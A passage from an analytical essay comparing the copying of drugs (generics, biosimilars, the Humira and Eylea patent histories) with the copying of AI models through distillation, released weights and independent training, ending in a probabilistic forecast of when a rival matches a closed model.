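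Distillation is more accurately treated as a third kind of copying, which shortens an independent training project but doesn't replace it. The distiller still has to pretrain or download a capable base model, and probably has to do its own reinforcement learning if it wants the student to handle long tasks. But it can start distilling a new teacher almost immediately. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A biosimilar maker, by contrast, may have to buy batches of the original over several years before it knows what to match.

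DeepSeek published the weights of its distilled models. If a company does the same with a student of a closed model, anyone with the chips to run the student can use some of the closed model's capabilities, even though the closed model's weights remain secret.

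## What drug-copying timelines can tell a forecaster about AI

A distiller can start copying an AI model on the day it goes on sale. A company that copies a drug may finish its product, win approval and then wait years for the right to sell it. The time between a drug's launch and the wide use of its copies has four parts:

- legal exclusion, while patents or drug law keep copies off the market
- technical work, in which a company develops the copy
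- proof, in which the company convinces a regulator that the copy is good
- uptake, in which doctors, pharmacists and insurers switch to the copy

Legal exclusion usually overlaps with the technical work and the proof, because a company can develop its copy while the original is still protected. Counted from the original's launch, the total delay is

D = max(L, S + T + R) + U

where L is the legal exclusion, S is the time before the copier starts, T is the technical work, R is the proof to the regulator, and U is the uptake. Suppose the law keeps copies out for 15 years and a copier could have an approved product after 11. The technical work could take four years longer without delaying the copy at all. A forecaster who knows only the total delay therefore can't tell how hard the drug was to copy.

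### How long American law protects a drug

A patent lasts 20 years from the application date, and companies usually apply before clinical trials begin, so some of that time passes before the drug is on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing* describes regulatory exclusivity, a protection that starts when the FDA approves the drug and doesn't depend on patents. The table combines this account with *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. AbbVie Inc* (2022), a decision about Humira by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

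| | Small-molecule drug | Biologic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest application for a copy | 5 years after approval, or 4 if the copier challenges a patent | 4 years after approval |
| Earliest approval of a copy | Whenever the FDA finishes its review | 12 years after approval |
| Extra exclusivity for a change that needs new trials | 3 years, for that change | None |
| If the originator sues over a patent | The copy waits up to 30 months | The copier may start selling, but risks paying damages |
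| Reward for the first copier | 180 days without other generics, if it defeats a patent | A period as the only interchangeable biosimilar |

Patents often last longer than these periods, but the number of patents on a drug is a poor guide to how long it goes without competition. In *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, Durvasula and Ouellette compare two drugs for lung disease. Singulair had one patent, and regulators approved its first generic about 14 years after the original. Esbriet had 20 patents that should have protected it for nearly 19 years, but a generic went on sale after eight years because the generic's maker challenged them.

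The number of patents per drug has risen sharply since the 1980s, and so has the number of patent challenges. The average time without a generic has stayed about the same, but it varies widely between drugs. In one dataset of small-molecule drugs approved from 1985 to 2014, 60 had more than 20 years without generic competition and 121 had less than seven.

### Patents on the manufacturing process

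A patent on a molecule blocks every copy, however it is made, while a process patent covers only one way of making the drug. A company can avoid a process patent by using another method. Generic makers often do this, but biosimilar makers find it harder. Song (2022), in *How Non-Product-Specific Manufacturing Patents Block Biosimilars*, examined the patents in American biosimilar lawsuits and found that over half covered manufacturing methods. Originators had applied for many of these years after their drugs were approved.

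Arti Rai, who earlier wrote with Price about trade secrets, has since studied how patents and secrecy work together. Jefferson and Rai (2026) argue in *The biologics manufacturing patent notice challenge* that the main difficulty for a biosimilar maker is that it can't find out in time which patents matter. They collected 965 American process patents from nine large companies. The companies held many more biologics patents in the United States than in Europe or Japan, partly because American law lets an applicant keep adding claims to an old application.

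Secrecy makes these patents harder to challenge. A company generally can't patent a process after selling the resulting product for more than a year. A biosimilar maker could use this rule to defeat a late patent, but the proof is in the originator's confidential files, and getting them requires a slow lawsuit. The procedure Congress set up also calls for the biosimilar maker to describe its own process to the originator first.

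Regeneron's eye drug Eylea shows how effectively patents can delay copying. The FDA approved it in 2011, and its exclusivity ended in May 2024. Regeneron sued six biosimilar makers, citing an average of 35 patents per case. It had filed for some of those patents 11 years after the drug's approval. Jefferson and Rai report that only Amgen had launched a copy in the United States, while European regulators had approved seven.

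### Humira in the United States and Europe

Humira is the clearest case because the same company had the same copy ready for both markets.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The FDA approves Humira |
| September 2016 | The FDA approves Amgen's copy, ABP 501 |
| End of 2016 | Humira's basic American patent expires |
| September 2017 | Amgen and AbbVie settle their patent dispute |
| October 2018 | Biosimilars go on sale in Europe |
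| January 2023 | Amgen's copy goes on sale in the United States |
| February 2026 | Biosimilars have about 60% of the American market |

GaBI Online's *Amgen's adalimumab biosimilar will only be launched in US in 2023* (2017) reports that the settlement set launch dates of 16 October 2018 in the European Union and 31 January 2023 in the United States. Amgen had finished the technical work and had FDA approval by September 2016, so the law accounts for essentially all of the 76 months between American approval and launch. A stricter estimate of the legal delay is the 51 months between the European and American launch dates, which excludes any time Amgen might have needed in 2016 and 2017 to build up production.

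Humira's 12 years of regulatory exclusivity ran out around 2014, so patents caused the delay. AbbVie obtained 132 patents besides the basic one, and the last of them expires in 2034. According to Pharmacy Times' *Humira Litigation Ends, Clearing Path to Biosimilar Launch*, AbbVie accused Amgen of infringing 61 patents and sued over ten. Amgen could legally have started selling its copy after FDA approval, but if it had then lost in court, it might have owed AbbVie a large share of the profits on one of the world's best-selling drugs. Instead of taking that risk, every company with an approved copy settled for an American launch date in 2023, and Amgen agreed to pay royalties.

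Even weak patents can deter a competitor if there are enough of them. Suppose a copier has an 80% chance of defeating each of ten patents and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of defeating all ten is only 11% (0.8¹⁰), and losing on one may be enough to keep it off the market. Real outcomes are less independent. AbbVie's 132 patents, for example, grew out of 20 original applications. The Patent Office took up five of the patents for review and found three invalid, and AbbVie withdrew the other two. The office declined to review 13 others because it judged them too solid to need it.

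Health plans that had paid for Humira sued AbbVie, claiming that it had used the sheer number of its patents to keep competitors out. The Seventh Circuit rejected the claim. It held that the law sets no limit on how many patents a company may own, and that the plans hadn't offered to prove that all 132 were invalid or irrelevant.

Legal protection also determined when copies launched in Europe. European regulators approved Amgen's copy in January 2017, about 21 months before sales began. *The Expiry of Humira® Market Exclusivity and the Entry of Adalimumab Biosimilars* explains that the main protection ended in most EU countries on 16 October 2018, although some patents on dosing remained. By then AbbVie itself claimed patent rights over only three of the nine conditions that Humira treats, so it could not have kept competitors out entirely. Brennan (2018), in *Battle Over Humira Begins in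 Europe as 5-Year Wait Begins in US*, counted at least four competitors within a week.

The 14 years between the approval of Humira and the approval of its first copy are also weak evidence that the drug was technically hard to copy. The United States had no approval route for biosimilars until 2010, and Amgen had little reason to finish its copy long before the basic patent expired. A copier that knows when a legal barrier will end may plan to finish its work around then.

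### What slowed Humira's copies after launch

*Use, Spending, and Prices of Adalimumab Following Biosimilar Competition* (Rome, Bhaskar and Kesselheim, 2024) found that biosimilars filled only 1.35% of American prescriptions for adalimumab (Humira) in the last quarter of 2023. New generics average 66% of their market in the first year. One reason for the difference is that only one of the nine Humira biosimilars in the study was "interchangeable", so pharmacists couldn't automatically substitute the others.

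Even so, the average price after rebates fell by 43% in a year, from $5,007 to $2,837 per prescription. Total use hardly changed, so AbbVie's American revenue fell almost entirely because of lower prices. AbbVie probably paid larger rebates to insurers and to pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for them. In return, they kept Humira on their formularies, the lists of drugs a plan covers. After rebates, Humira was cheaper than the biosimilars that had sales figures.

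Rebates also help to explain why Amgen launched its Humira biosimilar at two list prices, one 5% below Humira's and one 55% below (Byrne, 2023, *US market gets first biosimilar to AbbVie's Humira*). A high list price leaves room for a large rebate, which some buyers prefer to a low price.

Use of the copies rose after a large buyer dropped the original drug. GaBI Online's *Disruptor partnerships grow adalimumab biosimilar market share* (2025) reports that Humira still had 97% of the market in March 2024. On 1 April, CVS Caremark, one of the largest pharmacy benefit managers, removed Humira from its main national formularies. Its parent company had set up a subsidiary, Cordavis, to sell a biosimilar called Hyrimoz under its own label. According to BioSpace's *AbbVie's Humira Continues to Lose Market Share as Biosimilars Gain Ground*, biosimilars soon had about 18% of the market, and Hyrimoz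 alone had 13%.

The 60% biosimilar share for February 2026 appears in a report by Pearce IP, a law firm, and comes from Samsung Bioepis, which makes an adalimumab biosimilar. Part of the rise comes from including one distributor's own-label sales for the first time. The figure still excludes the Cordavis products, so the true share could be higher (Samsung Bioepis, 2026). Biosimilars therefore took up to three years to reach a majority of the market, compared with less than one for a typical generic.

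### The same four parts for AI models

| Part of the delay | Simple generic | Biosimilar | Released weights | Rival's own training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exclusion | At least 4 or 5 years, often longer with patents | At least 12 years, often longer with patents | None, apart from licence conditions | None in practice |
| Technical work | About 2½ years | Most of 7 to 10 years | Hours to days | Months |
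| Proof to a regulator | Over 2 years | Included above | None | None |
| Uptake | 66% of the market in the first year, on average | Under 2% in the first year for Humira | No good measure | No good measure |

In the United States, no regulator has to approve a copied AI model before a company sells it. With L and R close to zero, the formula for an AI model reduces to D = S + T + U. The starting time S is also small, and can be negative, because an AI developer is usually already training its next model when a rival releases a better one.

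Uptake is harder to estimate. A company can often change models by altering a few lines of software, but it may want to test the new model on its own work first. Large companies also have lists of approved suppliers, which may slow a switch much as formularies do. A cloud company that hosts many models could act like CVS and steer customers towards one it has a stake in.

Humira's history suggests that a forecaster should track prices as well as market share, since a copy can force down the original's price before many people use the copy. AI prices can also fall quickly. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, Hulse, Newby and colleagues compare a language model that cost $20 per million input tokens in early 2023 with DeepSeek, which charged $0.14 in January 2025, 99% less. But these are different products, and cheaper computing would have lowered prices even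 without copying.

### What the law does about copying AI models

Someone who downloads released weights usually has the developer's permission, subject to a licence such as Kimi K3's. The legal disputes are mostly about distilling closed models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the American laws that might apply, as do Hulse and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Fenwick.

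| Law | What it could protect | Main weakness against distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A developer's code | The distiller copies only answers, which usually have no human author |
| Patents | A training method | Outsiders can't easily tell which method a company used |
| Trade secrets | Weights, source code and hidden reasoning | Any customer can obtain ordinary answers |
| Contract | The provider's terms of service | A court may not ban a model trained in breach of them |
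| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Systems with restricted access | Breaking the terms of service generally isn't enough |

Sokhansanj calls patents a poor fit for distillation, because distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method, and points out that the leading developers haven't claimed infringement. Hulse and colleagues, however, think a developer could patent the whole procedure of generating answers with a new kind of teacher model and training a student on them, and could also claim the resulting student as a product of that procedure. Fenwick has an interest in recommending patents, but it concedes in its article that the developer would have to detect the infringement, perhaps with watermarks that survive in the student.

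Patents on AI training methods would resemble the process patents on biologics. A single patent could apply to many models, and a rival could avoid it by using a different method. But a biosimilar maker has to describe its process to the FDA and is usually under pressure to share that description with the originator. An AI developer doesn't have to describe its training to anyone, so a patent owner may never learn that its patent was infringed.

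The trade-secret argument is strongest where distillers use fake accounts or deceptive prompts to extract a model's hidden instructions. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that anyone could look up one at a time. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling would extend to distillation, because the case also involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

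Computer-fraud law is more promising, but it covers how the distiller gets access, not what it learns. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021 that people allowed to use a system don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A distiller could still be breaking it by returning with false names or borrowed passwords after a developer has cut it off. That would cover much of what Anthropic alleges against Chinese companies, though an American judgment may be hard to enforce against them.

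None of these laws stops a rival from selling an equivalent model that it trained independently. AI has no counterpart to a patent on a molecule, which keeps every copy off the market until a known date. Distillation is also common. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

In April 2026 the White House warned in a memorandum of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities to distil American AI models, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. The White House also suggested that developers share information about distillers with each other and the government. Sokhansanj supports such sharing and wants antitrust guidance so that competitors can do it safely, but he opposes any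 new property right in a model's answers. He first wants a government institute to study how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter of 24 July, argues for keeping distillation legal. Its signatories, who include Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, call distillation a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction from closed models. OpenAI signed although it had accused DeepSeek in February of free-riding. Anthropic did not sign. Since even these companies accept measures against fraudulent access, such measures seem more likely to become law than a ban on distillation.

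### Whether the drug record predicts the AI record

A biosimilar takes about eight years to develop. Open-weight models have matched the best closed models on public tests after about four months, and the lag on private tests is about nine months. A forecaster who applied the biosimilar timeline to AI would therefore overestimate the lag by a factor of about 24 on public tests and 11 on private tests.

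These figures also measure slightly different things, because eight years is the length of a project and four months is the gap between two companies reaching the same level. Comparing one project with another makes the difference larger, since Meta's copy of GPT-3 took an estimated 78 days of work, about a 37th of eight years. Even without a regulator, the timelines wouldn't match, because a biosimilar maker would still spend years creating cells and adjusting its process.

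The analogy does better at ranking the two regimes. Generics take less time and money to develop than biosimilars, and copying released weights takes less of both than training an equivalent model. But the gaps differ greatly in size. A biosimilar takes less than twice as long as a simple generic, whereas four months is about 60 times the two days that Hyperstack needed to get K3 running. The ranking is also easy to predict without any knowledge of drugs, because someone who has the product can duplicate it sooner than someone who has to reinvent it. The correct ranking is therefore only weak support for the analogy.

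Even among drugs, the ranking by difficulty of copying reflects the technical work more than the total delay. Singulair, a small molecule, went about 14 years without a generic, while Humira, which is much harder to copy, went 15 years without a biosimilar in most of the EU. Two drugs can't establish a general rule, but they show that legal protection can keep a large technical difference from having much effect on when copies appear. AI models have no comparable protection, so technical differences should affect the timing more.

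With a closed model, the harder kind of copying can happen before the easy kind. A drug's patents expire and generics can then follow, but no law sets a date by which a developer must release its weights. Copying the weights, the easy kind, may therefore never become possible, and a rival will usually produce an equivalent model first.

### How long the original stays valuable

Whether a lag is short depends partly on how long the product stays valuable. Humira's first American copy arrived two decades after the drug was approved, when Humira's sales were still near their peak, at over $20 billion in 2022. By contrast, the median leading model on Epoch AI's index of overall capability has stayed at the top for only about seven weeks.

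If customers pay extra only for the best model, the extra revenue would end after seven weeks. An open-weight rival that took four months (about 17 weeks) to catch up would arrive ten weeks too late to take any of it. If customers went on paying extra for a year, the rival would be available for two-thirds of that time. The actual period is probably somewhere in between, since developers continue to sell models that are no longer their best.

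The seven-week figure is a sign of how quickly a better model can appear, although that model sometimes comes from the same developer. The fastest closed competitors probably catch up well before the open-weight ones, so an investor who looks only at the open-weight lag would overestimate how long a leader stays ahead.

Drug companies also try to make the copied product obsolete. In August 2023, three months before Eylea's 12-year exclusivity ran out, Regeneron won approval for a stronger version that patients need less often. By 2024 the new version accounted for a fifth of Eylea's $6 billion in sales. Copies of the old version may therefore enter a shrinking market. Leading AI developers also make their older models obsolete by releasing better ones every few months.

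The absolute lag matters more to a government worried about misuse. Dangerous flaws that a closed model can find in widely used software remain dangerous after a better model appears. A four-month lag gives the software's maintainers about four months to repair them before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That is little time for a hospital or a power company, even if it is long enough for the developer to earn most of its profit.

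### A forecast for one closed model

Suppose an American developer launches a closed model on 1 November 2026 and it leads on most tests that day. People outside the company could get the model itself if its weights became public, or an equivalent if a rival trained one and released it. These two events need separate forecasts.

The weights could become public if the developer released them or if someone leaked or stole them. No good base rate exists, but a reasonable guess is a 4% chance each year. A developer has little reason to give away a product that earns money, and it can keep the weights on its own machines. Llama's weights leaked within days, but only after Meta had given them to outside researchers. If the weights became public, companies with enough chips could offer the model as a service within days.

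For a rival, a match means that another developer releases the weights of a model that equals the original's launch-day average on a fixed set of tests. The forecast counts models that used some distillation, because outsiders usually can't tell. Recent lags suggest a median of five months on public tests and nine on private ones. Suppose also that one lag in ten is at least twice the median, and that there is a 10% chance that the recent pattern breaks down and no match arrives within two years. The chance of a match within t months is then roughly

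P(t) = 0.9 × Φ(ln(t ÷ m) ÷ 0.54)

where m is the median lag and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Time after launch | Weights become public | Rival matches on public tests | Rival matches on private tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 2% | 57% | 20% |
| 12 months | 4% | 85% | 63% |
| 24 months | 8% | 90% | 87% |

The estimates for the weights should rise if someone steals a leading model's weights, if developers start installing closed models on their customers' computers, or if a leading developer begins to release its retired models. A constant 4% a year is probably too high at first and too low later, because a developer has less to lose by releasing an older model.

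The estimates for a rival depend most on the private-test lag of the next few leading models. Two consecutive lags of more than a year would be a good reason to raise the nine-month median. Measures against distillation could also lengthen the lag. If the private-test median doubled to 18 months, roughly as Saif Khan's estimate for Chinese developers implies, the chance of a match within a year would fall from 63% to about 20%. But if the lag stayed the same after developers had blocked most distillation, that would suggest rivals never depended on it much.

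A change in what companies publish would affect the forecast too. If the strongest open-weight developers stopped releasing their best models, rivals might catch up with the leading developers just as fast, but outsiders would have nothing to download. If leading developers kept new models private for longer before launch, the measured lag would shrink even if no one got better at copying.
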